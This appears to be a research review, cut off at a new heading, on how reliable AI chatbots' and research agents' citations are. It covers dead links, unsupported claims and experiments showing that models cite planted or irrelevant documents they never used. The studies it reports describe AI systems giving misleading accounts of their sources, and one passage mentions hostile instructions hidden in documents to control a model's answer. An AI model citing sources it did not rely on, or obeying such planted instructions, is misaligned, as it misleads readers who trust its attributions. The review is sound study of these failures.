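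A larger test by Rao and colleagues used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 web addresses that three models returned, 8.2 per cent failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in medicine. The addresses came from the search tools' records, so the total probably includes pages that the answers never cited.

Dead links are also the easiest failure to fix. On a sample of 435 of these questions, Rao and colleagues let the models check their links with a small program and replace the dead ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, mostly because sites block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, only 11 per cent were dead.

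### Pages on the wrong subject

A working link can still lead to the wrong page. DeepSeek credited 115 of the Tow Center's 200 excerpts to the wrong source. However, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that citations in research reports fairly rarely lead to pages on an entirely different subject.

The researchers tested 14 models on questions from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search problems. They ran every model inside the same research agent, which they had set up, so the results apply to the models and not to commercial products such as ChatGPT. A program paired each sentence of a report with each web address cited for it and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and, separately, whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

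| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven proprietary models, between 81 and 96 per cent of citations led to a page on the right topic. The true share may be a little higher, since the judge assessed the topic from at most 5,000 characters of each page and could have missed a relevant passage further down.

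### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

The last column of the table is much lower than the other two for every model shown. GPT-5.4's links always worked and nearly always led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of those pages supported the sentence that cited them. Liu and colleagues give an older example of the same failure, in which an engine claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA article it cited was about a different achievement, the telescope's first confirmation of such a planet.

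The column that Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy measures support, and its rules are strict. A citation fails if the judge is uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage is treated as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. Each cited page has to support the sentence by itself. The two citations for the claim comparing Berlin with Hamburg get full marks under ALCE, but both would probably fail here. These rules probably lower the scores of reports that combine sources.

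Onweller and colleagues may also have tested each model on only about 30 questions in this comparison. They give a total of 130, but the share of questions on which each model produced a properly cited report is always a multiple of 1/30. The gap between 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but differences of a few points could be.

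In one experiment, two models were limited to between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, and their reports were scored at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports the facts | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was about 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6), though the paper's summary gives it as about 42 per cent. Links worked and pages were on topic more than 92 per cent of the time at every limit, so an audit that checked only these would have missed the drop.

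Onweller and colleagues think the models suffer from information overload and mix up facts from different pages. That could be right, but the scoring rules could also explain the result. A model that has read more pages may write more sentences that combine several of them, and those sentences fail when the judge compares them with one page at a time. Rescoring each sentence in the same reports against all its cited pages together would help distinguish the two explanations. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each score, and a report based on two tool calls may contain very few.

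Other benchmarks of research agents give quite different figures. Rao and colleagues report that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78 to 94 per cent across systems. The benchmark includes reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, OpenAI Deep Research and versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with search. Rao and colleagues also report that the best system, which they do not name, reached only 65 per cent for citation quality on DRACO (Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of accuracy, completeness and objectivity. They point out that DeepResearch Bench assumes that cited pages can be retrieved. If, for example, 18.5 per cent of a system's links are dead and 80 per cent of the live ones support their claims, the system scores 80 per cent when the dead links are left out and 65 per cent when they count as failures.

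### Google's AI Overviews

Google places summaries called AI Overviews above its search results and says that more than two billion people see them. Press reports in 2026 said that about one in nine claims in these summaries was unsupported. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, for which Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single facts and compared each one with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

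Of 98,020 claims, 11.0 per cent were unsupported. For 7.0 per cent of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact; for 2.7 per cent, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4 per cent, the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. About 42 per cent of overviews had no unsupported claims. Overviews that cited more credible websites were barely better supported than the rest, so choosing better sources would probably not solve the problem.

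Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, a much higher rate of agreement than the judges of whole research reports achieved in *Time to REFLECT*. Missing and changed pages create more uncertainty than the verdicts do. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14 per cent of the citations. If those sites supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Many claims about the weather also failed the check because the forecasts changed before the researchers could save them, even though the claims were correct when Google displayed them.

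The share of unsupported claims would be higher than 11 per cent under a stricter test. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even when a page backed it only in vaguer terms. Counting those claims as unsupported would raise the share to 15.4 per cent. They also accepted support from any page cited in the overview, so a claim with the wrong link beside it could still count as supported.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, audited the same product for the *New York Times* in early 2026 and found that the cited sources supported only 67 per cent of claims. It examined 4,876 claims from 1,609 queries. About 91 per cent of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported. Search Engine Land describes one overview that said Bob Marley's home opened as a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. Its sources either did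 not support that date or conflicted with it.

The two audits may both be right, because they used different questions and defined the source differently. Xu and colleagues used popular searches, half of them about sport, while Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult trivia questions that Google considers unrepresentative of what people search for. Google often links to a highlighted passage within a page. Oumi gave its judge only that passage, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full page. Oumi's rate is therefore closer to what a reader finds on first clicking the link, while Xu and colleagues' lower rate better estimates how often the page contains no support.

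### Claims with no citation

YouChat is the clearest case of missing citations. Its recall was low largely because many sentences had no citation, but 63.6 per cent of its citations were accurate. The test by Onweller and colleagues starts from the links, so it misses uncited sentences. In the AI Overviews, the closest equivalent is the 7.0 per cent of claims that no cited page mentioned.

The largest audit of news answers is EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC and other public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German international broadcaster DW (2025). DW reports that 31 per cent of answers had serious sourcing problems, a category that combines missing, misleading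 and incorrect attributions, and that 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. Gemini had at least one significant issue in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, and EBU (2025) attributes this largely to its sourcing.

### Which rates can be compared?

The audits counted different things, so their failure rates don't belong on one scale.

| Audit | What counts as one case | Judge | Share that failed |
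|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | A sentence and all the pages cited for it | Crowdworkers | 48.5% |
| Columbia Journalism Review, 2025 | An attempt to identify a news article | Researchers | Over 60% |
| EBU, 2025 | The sourcing of a whole answer | Journalists | 31% |
| Rao and colleagues, 2026 (DeepResearch Bench) | A web address | Program | 5.4–18.5% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | A sentence and one cited page | Language model | 23–76% |
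| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | A single fact and all the pages its overview cites | Language model | 11.0% |
| Oumi, 2026 | A claim and the highlighted passages | Oumi's own model | 33% |

The same answers can produce different failure rates depending on the unit counted. If an answer contains ten claims and one is unsupported, the failure rate is 10 per cent by claim but 100 per cent by answer. The figures of 48.5 per cent from 2023 and 11 per cent from 2026 do not show that citations have become four times more reliable, because the earlier audit used harder questions and judged whole sentences, including those with no citation, against the pages cited for each one.

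Inaccessible pages can reverse the ranking of two models. In the main test by Rao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly more dead links than GPT-5.1 (9.4 against 8.5 per cent). In their later experiment, before the models could check their own links, GPT-5.1 had over three times as many as Claude (16.0 against 4.9 per cent). That experiment used a fifth of the questions and counted a link as dead only if the page returned a "not found" error, leaving other errors unclassified. Onweller and colleagues, by contrast, count a page that blocks their program as a failed link.

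Comparisons within one audit are safer because the questions and rules stay the same. On DeepResearch Bench, Gemini's research agent produced more dead links than OpenAI's, and the gap is far larger than the margin of error. *Cited but Not Verified* found a gap between how often links work and how often the linked pages support the claim. That gap is also reliable because both measurements cover the same citations, although its exact size depends on the strict scoring. Comparisons over time also need care. The EBU audit reports some improvement on a BBC study from earlier in 2025, but the EBU warns that its results, which cover many broadcasters, can't be compared directly with the BBC's.

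Oumi made a better comparison over time by running the same questions in late 2025, when Gemini 2 produced the overviews, and again after Google had switched to Gemini 3. More answers were correct the second time, but the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi checked only the highlighted passages, so part of that rise could have come from a change in what Google highlights, even if the full pages supported the answers as well as before.

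## Did the answer depend on the source it cites?

Checking a claim against the page cited for it can't tell us whether the model used that page or wrote the claim from memory, as the Berlin example showed. To find out, researchers make a deliberate change to the model's input, called an intervention, and observe how the answer and its citations respond.

### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat and colleagues (2024, preprint) called a citation faithful if the system had retrieved the document and the document both supported the statement and causally affected it. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), applies the last two conditions to the claim that the statement expresses. The change matters because systems often attach citations to very short phrases. In one of the paper's examples,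 the citation is attached to the single word "tallest", and the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Many documents contain the word "tallest" without supporting that claim.

Nobody can observe the causal condition directly, so Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences of a citation being faithful. First, as in the Bonn example, changing the relevant information in the cited document should change either the statement or how the model reaches it. Second, adding an irrelevant document should not change the citations if the answer stays the same. They tested only the second consequence. The first is hard to test from outside because a model that keeps its answer may have switched to other evidence, which only its internal workings would show. Failing either test is evidence that a citation is unfaithful, but passing one does not prove that it is faithful.

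### Planting words in another document

The experiment tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. The model first answered each question with citations. The experimenters then took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, appended it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for the same phrase, they counted this as post-rationalization.

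In one case the model was asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. The experimenters then added the actor's name to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. On the second run, the model cited the Nixon article as well as documents 1 and 2.

| Document that received the phrase | Tests built | Same phrase in the new answer | Altered document cited for it | Share |
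|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The percentages leave out about a third of the tests. Altering a document sometimes changed the answer, and Wallat and colleagues discarded those cases because there was no longer a matching phrase whose citations they could compare. That is reasonable, but the result applies only to answers that stayed the same. As shares of all the tests, including those discarded, the figures would be 9, 39 and 35 per cent.

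The abstract's claim that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness goes beyond what the test can show. The test measures how often the model cites an altered document, not how many of its ordinary citations are post-rationalized, and in the *Rocky* case the model may well have used documents 1 and 2. The Nixon article also doesn't support the claim it is cited for, so a careful reader would catch the error. The worrying kind of post-rationalized citation supports its claim but had no part in producing it. Planting gives only indirect evidence of such citations, by showing that Command R+ often attaches a citation where it finds matching words. Some of its correct citations probably arose in the same way, but this table doesn't show how many.

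The gap between 12 and 57 per cent suggests that matching words have more effect in a document on the right subject. But position may explain part of the gap, because the altered relevant documents replaced the originals, while the random ones came last, as a sixth document. Command R+ cited the first document more than twice as often as the fifth.

### What happens without the planted words?

A raw citation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited the same document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, 2026) therefore added a control in which the context is the same except for the planted words. Subtracting the control rate from the planted rate gives the effect of the planted words.

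They used a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave it five passages per question, and required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence and appended them to another passage. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

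These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Passage that received the words | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for the claim | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 points |
| Taken from another question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 points |
| Cited for another sentence; citation counted anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |
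| Cited for another sentence; citation counted only on the matching claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 points |

The zero in the first row follows from the design. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chose the most probable next word, so it had to repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. The design did not determine the control rate for passages from another question, which Khan and Bhuyan measured as 17 in 7,625 across all their models and datasets.

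The raw rate of 84 per cent in the third row is a misleading measure of post-rationalization. It counts citations anywhere in the answer, and the model had already cited all 69 passages for other sentences before planting. After planting, eleven of the answers no longer cited the passage at all. Counting only citations on the matching claim shows an effect about the same size as in the first row, although 69 claims are too few to measure it well.

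This correction doesn't overturn the 55 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found for documents cited for something else, because they too counted a citation only when it was attached to the same phrase, as in the last row. The rates in the two studies may differ for several reasons. Command R+ could add the altered document to its citations without dropping another, whereas Qwen had to drop the original citation to make room. Khan and Bhuyan also kept every claim in the count. They found that the four words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even with nothing planted, because the model had written them the first time, so their reappearance is weak evidence of an effect from planting.

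The rate also depends on the material. It was 14.8 per cent on HAGRID and 9.1 per cent on QAMPARI, both based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 per cent on RAGTruth, which consists of web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. Like the 57 per cent, these figures measure how often citations follow a planted phrase. The rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

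### Does training on correct answers help?

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a stored correct one. R-Search also earns rewards for steps in its search, but none of the three agents' rewards depend on which passage the agent cites. An agent trained to find correct answers might still learn to keep track of where it found them.

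Khan and Bhuyan found no sign of that. On Natural Questions, citations followed the planted words for 12.8, 14.1 and 14.7 per cent of the agents' claims, compared with 14.0 per cent for the original model. R-Search did slightly worse than the original on all four datasets. On RAGTruth the difference was too large to attribute to chance (5.9 against 2.9 per cent), though it shrank under other ways of counting.

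The results rule out an improvement more firmly on RAGTruth than on Natural Questions. On RAGTruth, the margins of error allow a gain of less than one point for any of the agents. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 could have reduced the rate by as much as 6.9 points, nearly half, without the study detecting it. The agents were also working under unfamiliar conditions, because they were trained to search in several steps but here received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of the Natural Questions items, against 30 per cent for the original model, so the comparison does not cover quite the same claims. The study shows that rewarding correct answers does not reliably produce faithful citations when the evidence is fixed, but it did not test how these agents behave when they choose their own sources.

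### Does the planted passage now support the claim?

Both experiments treat a citation of the altered passage as a mistake. But a model told to answer only from the passages might cite that one because it now contains the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan concede that this is possible and that they didn't check the flagged cases by hand.

The Nixon article clearly fails the "according to" test for the claim about *Rocky*, because an actor's name at the end of a speech doesn't show what roles he played. The Joker case is less clear, because a reader who had the question in mind might complete "Heath Ledger plays the" in a passage full of references to the Joker. For 186 of the 499 questions from Natural Questions, all five passages came from a single Wikipedia article, so the planted words landed in text about the right subject, where they could come close to making a real statement. Passages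 from another question mostly avoid this problem, but planted words still drew citations to them for 40 of 371 claims. Partial support may therefore explain some of the effect but probably not most of it.

Wallat and colleagues tested the objection by taking the cases in which Command R+ had cited the altered document and running the question again with only that document in the input. If the planted phrase had turned the document into a real source, the model should have been able to answer from it. The model reproduced the original statement in 14 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on where the phrase had been inserted. With documents it had originally cited, it did so in 30 to 41 per cent of cases, based on the counts in the paper (the text gives the upper figure as 43 per cent).

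They conclude that most altered documents do not contain the claim. This is likely, but the numbers support it less strongly than they appear to. Even when given the original sources, the model reproduced the statement less than half the time, so its failure to do so with an altered document is weak evidence that the document lacks the claim. The model could also have reproduced some statements from memory. A run with no documents would have shown how many, but the experiment did not include one.

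The planted words could also have influenced the second answer, and if they did, citing them would be accurate in the causal sense. But the model didn't need them, because it had already given the same answer without them. It is also unclear in the other main family of tests whether a source can contribute to an answer that would have been the same anyway.

### Taking sources away

The simplest removal test is called leave-one-out. The experimenter deletes one source from the model's input and measures how much less probable the model's original statement becomes. The model doesn't write a new answer. It processes the old one word by word, and the experimenter reads off the probability that it gives to each word. For source i the score is:

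score(i) = log p(statement | all sources) − log p(statement | all sources except i)

A large score means that the statement depended on that source. The test needs a separate run for every source, which gets expensive when the sources are single sentences in long documents. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the cost by deleting many sentences at once, at random, and working out afterwards which deletions mattered. Each random deletion keeps or drops every sentence with equal chance. Write vᵢ = 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes, and let f be the probability of the original statement under that deletion. The method then fits a linear model:

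log( f / (1 − f) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of keeping sentence i. The left side is a rescaled probability, which suits a linear model better because it isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. The resulting model is sparse, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Sparsity also reduces the number of runs needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible for an answer.

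Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using Wikipedia questions, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. Deleting the sentences it ranked highest generally lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as deleting those picked by other methods, including leave-one-out and the model's attention weights. This shows that the method predicts the effects of deletion well, but not whether those effects are the right measure of whether the model used a sentence.

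A test of influence can find things that a test of support cannot. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a search for supporting text will find nothing, but ContextCite should point to the sentence that the model misread. When experimenters hid hostile instructions in a document to control the answer, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

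ContextCite chooses its sources after the model has finished writing, but by their measured effect on what the model wrote. This also complicates the view of Wallat and colleagues that citations added after the answer are unfaithful by design. Faithfulness seems to depend on how a system selects a citation, and only indirectly on when.

### When two documents state the same fact

Removal tests run into trouble when sources overlap. Suppose documents 1 and 2 both state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and that a rather ignorant model gives the answer "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 if it has either document and 0.20 if it has neither. (The numbers are invented.)

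| Documents in the input | Probability of "Berlin" | Probability according to the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Document 1 only | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Document 2 only | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Deleting both documents lowers the answer's log-probability by log(0.95/0.20), or 1.56, so the answer depended on the pair. Leave-one-out misses this dependence because deleting either document alone leaves the answer's probability at 0.95, which gives each document a score of log(0.95/0.95), or zero.

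The random deletions in ContextCite do better, because a quarter of them remove both documents. Fitted to the four cases in the table (ignoring the sparsity penalty), the linear model gives each document a positive weight of about 2.2, so it detects that they matter. But it adds their effects together, so no choice of weights can represent that either document is enough on its own, and the model wrongly predicts that removing one would make the answer less likely.

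The model's memory can act as another copy of the fact. A real model has memorized the capital of Germany, so its probability for the answer would stay near 0.95 even with no documents, and every score would be close to zero. That would show that the model didn't need the documents to answer, but not that it ignored them, since it might have taken the answer from document 1 and used its memory only when that document was removed.

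Editing the documents can help show whether the answer came from them or from the model's memory. If we change both documents to name Bonn and the model then answers "Bonn", it must be following the documents, because its memory supports a different answer. But a model may behave differently when the documents conflict with its memory than when they agree, so this test isn't a perfect guide to the original answer either.

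This kind of overlap is probably common. On average, Command R+ cited three of its five documents for a single statement, which suggests that several often contained the same information. When sources overlap, a tester should delete them as a group before concluding that none of them mattered.

### Using removal to train citations

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to teach a model which sentences to cite. They score a proposed set of citations by two deletions. Deleting the cited sentences should make the statement less probable, which shows that they were necessary. Deleting everything else should leave it probable, which shows that they were sufficient. When the two scores are added, the terms for the full input cancel:

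reward = log p(statement | cited sentences only) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

The Berlin case shows how this reward treats overlapping sources. Suppose the input also includes the night-life page, and that page has no effect on the answer. Citing only document 1 earns 0, because document 2 supports the answer equally well. Citing both documents earns 1.56, and citing only the night-life page earns −1.56. The reward therefore favours citing every copy of a fact, which is defensible. But citing both documents and the night-life page also earns 1.56, so the formula does not discourage adding irrelevant citations.

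To prevent padding, Chuang and colleagues limited the length of citations and balanced the training examples so that the preferred ones were not systematically longer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one document, a model trained without this balancing cited much longer passages, and its citation precision was 62.9 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent with balancing.

The method starts from an eight-billion-parameter model that already writes citations. For each statement, the model generates up to ten sets of citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers also used the winning sets as training examples. With both steps, average citation F1 across five datasets rose from 73.8 to 79.1. The experiment shows that training on influence improves support. But GPT-4o scored the citations by judging whether the cited sentences support the statement, so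 a well-matched citation would score the same even if the model had never used it.

Results on the same benchmark suggest that sources that influence an answer often support it too. Citations that ContextCite chose only by their influence on a small model's answers had an F1 of 68.9, slightly higher than the 65.6 for citations GPT-4o wrote when prompted to cite. The comparison is rough because the answers came from different models.

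Khan and Bhuyan similarly propose using their own test in training, to penalise a model whenever its citation follows a planted phrase. A model trained that way might learn only to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, so its developers would need a different test to check whether its citations had become more faithful.

### Correct, cited and influential

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that separately records whether the answer is correct, whether it cites the documents that the benchmark lists as evidence, and whether each retrieved document influenced it. Combining the last two gives every document one of four labels.

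| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is an unfortunate name, since the document exists and may well support the claim. But the separation is sound, and the category of uncited influential documents is a useful addition because Wallat and colleagues define only when a given citation is faithful. Every citation in a list could meet their definition even if the list leaves out a document that influenced the answer.

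There is little evidence for the third layer. Faizan and Alharthi ran a three-billion-parameter model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA. It answered 53.5 per cent correctly, and its citations matched the listed documents with an average F1 of 71.6 per cent. They switched removal off for this experiment because testing ten documents takes about eleven runs per question. Their results show an average influence of zero only because removal was off.

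Only one worked example covers influence. It asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have. According to the removal test, one was "used" and the other was a "hallucinated citation", while seven of the eight uncited documents were influential.

These labels depend heavily on how the system sets its threshold. The threshold is the median score of the documents retrieved for that question, unless the median falls below a fixed minimum. About half the documents therefore count as influential by design, and ties at the median can raise that share, which may be why eight out of ten count here. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the paper reports a mean of 0.97 for this example. If that is the mean over the ten documents, none of them can have scored below about 0.65. In that case, removing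 the document behind the "hallucinated" citation still changed the answer or its citations a great deal, though less than removing the others did.

A high score may also mean little. The system had no access to the model's probabilities, so it compared the words of the answer before and after removing each document, and a small model can easily reword an answer without changing its content. A low score doesn't prove that a document had no effect. Removing it might lower the probability of a word from 0.9 to 0.6, but the text stays the same if that word is still the model's first choice. The example shows that an answer with a perfect list of citations can still be sensitive to other documents, but not how often this happens.

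### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

If the cited page fully supports a claim, there is a good case that nothing more is needed. The page is equally strong evidence for the claim however the model came to write it. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference to cite has done nothing wrong, and readers of the footnote lose nothing. Readers can also check support by comparing two texts, whereas hardly any of them could test whether the model's answer changes when the page is removed. And when two documents state the same fact, readers can easily see that both support the claim, even though it may be impossible to tell which one the model used.

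Requiring citations to be faithful could make answers less useful. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Readers would know more about where the answer came from but would lose a link that could help them check it. A system could avoid this by keeping the link and stating that it found the page after answering.

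The best argument on the other side is that a post-rationalizing model looks for a document that agrees with its answer, whereas a good historian who looks up a date will correct it if the reference book disagrees. For example, a model might remember a drug dose from an old guideline, and its search might return both that guideline and a newer one with a lower dose. If the model gives the old dose and cites the old guideline, the citation fully supports the answer. A reader who follows the link sees the dose confirmed, but this isn't an independent check, because the model picked that document for matching its answer. Faithfulness would at least mean that the documents influenced the answer, though it wouldn't solve the problem alone, since a model could also read only the old guideline and cite it faithfully.

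Readers often can't judge for themselves whether a source supports an answer to a legal or medical question, so Wallat and colleagues want them to be able to rely on the credibility of a source that the model really used. An experiment by Cohen-Wang and colleagues gives this some backing. They asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, whether its own answers were correct, and it judged better when it saw only the sentences that had most influenced an answer than when it saw the whole input. But the selected text was also much shorter, and shortening the input in the same way improved the model's answers too. A comparison with an equally short set of sentences that support the answer would show whether selecting by influence itself helps.

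The case for checking only whether the source supports the answer seems stronger for a single claim and a reader who opens and understands the source. It is weaker for anyone responsible for a system over time. When a hospital replaces an outdated guideline in its document collection, the answers need to change too, and they will change only if they depend on the documents. Two systems could get the same score in an audit of support the day before the replacement, even if one would adopt the new dose and the other would keep giving the old one.

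## Do a model's internals and stated reasoning show how it reached an answer?

Planting and removing documents can show that an answer depends on a source, but not how the model used the source. To find that out, researchers have studied the model's internal activity, which they can record and alter if they have its weights, and the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. Anyone can read that reasoning, but it may not be what produced the answer.

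### Activation patching

The models in these studies pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs. In activation patching, experimenters run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes.

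To find out how a model decides whether to cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used PopQA, a set of short questions about single facts, and gave the model one document with each question. The prompt told it to put "[1]" after information from the document, and to answer from memory without a citation if the document was irrelevant. The procedure has four steps:

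1. In the clean run, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for the capital of Uganda.
2. In the corrupted run, the question is the same, but the document states an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form.
3. In both runs, the experimenters record how strongly the model prefers an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. They measure this as the difference between the two symbols' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.
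4. They repeat the corrupted run with one component's activations copied from the clean run, and measure the preference again.

The score for that component is:

score = (patched preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference)

Suppose the preference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching one head raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, so the patch restored half of the difference. Experimenters can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. The two directions can give different results. If the model cites only when two heads are both active, restoring just one has no effect, but disrupting either one prevents the citation.

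### What the model does when it cites

Citing in Llama depends on many components rather than a single one. The process van Dort and Heuss describe starts with the first-layer MLP, which adds information to the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document. That information then reaches the second "Uganda", in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but patching the activations at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Those activations seem to record that the name has already appeared in the document. Many heads and MLPs between layers 10 and 20 add to the effect, and later components, including a head in layer 24, raise the bracket's score relative to the full stop.

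Giving a single head, L15H8 in layer 15, its activations from the corrupted run removed more than 60 per cent of the citation behaviour. This percentage appears to refer to the score above, not to the share of citations that disappeared. In the invented example, a loss of 60 per cent would leave a preference of 0.4, and the model would still narrowly favour the bracket. Restoring a single head in the corrupted run typically recovered only 10 to 30 per cent.

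The components also have some effect outside the examples used to find them. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 restored over 90 per cent of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, and multiplying the necessary ones by 0.6 removed 9 of the 13 it had wrongly added. On HotpotQA, a harder task where the model has several documents to choose from, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent, which leaves nearly all of that task unexplained.

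Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on the shallow rule of matching names between the document and the question. This fits the earlier finding that a few planted words can attract a citation. However, their irrelevant documents had the same structure and type of relation as the relevant ones. For a question about Uganda's capital, for example, a typical irrelevant document would give the capital of another country. The name is then almost all that separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, so even a model that read carefully would have to compare names. Testing the model on a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would help distinguish careful reading from simple matching.

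The experiment also provides little evidence about whether any particular citation is faithful. It measures what makes the model print a bracket after it names Kampala, not whether "Kampala" came from the document or from memory. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not trace how the model produces the answer. They report that the activations at the answer itself were not among the most decisive for citing, and they take this as a sign that answering and citing may be separate processes. But they also describe a cluster of effects at the same position, where earlier signals come together, so the separation is still a hypothesis.

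MIRAGE, a method that Qi, Sarti and colleagues published in 2024, finds the words in an answer that depend on the retrieved documents and uses gradients to attribute them to particular passages. A gradient estimates how much the score of an answer word would change if the model's representation of an input word changed very slightly. Unlike the average importance of a head, this gives a result for each individual answer. But a tiny change to a passage's representation can affect the answer differently from removing the passage or rewriting the fact it contains, so the attributions still need checking against tests that make those larger changes.

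### Reading and editing the stated reasoning

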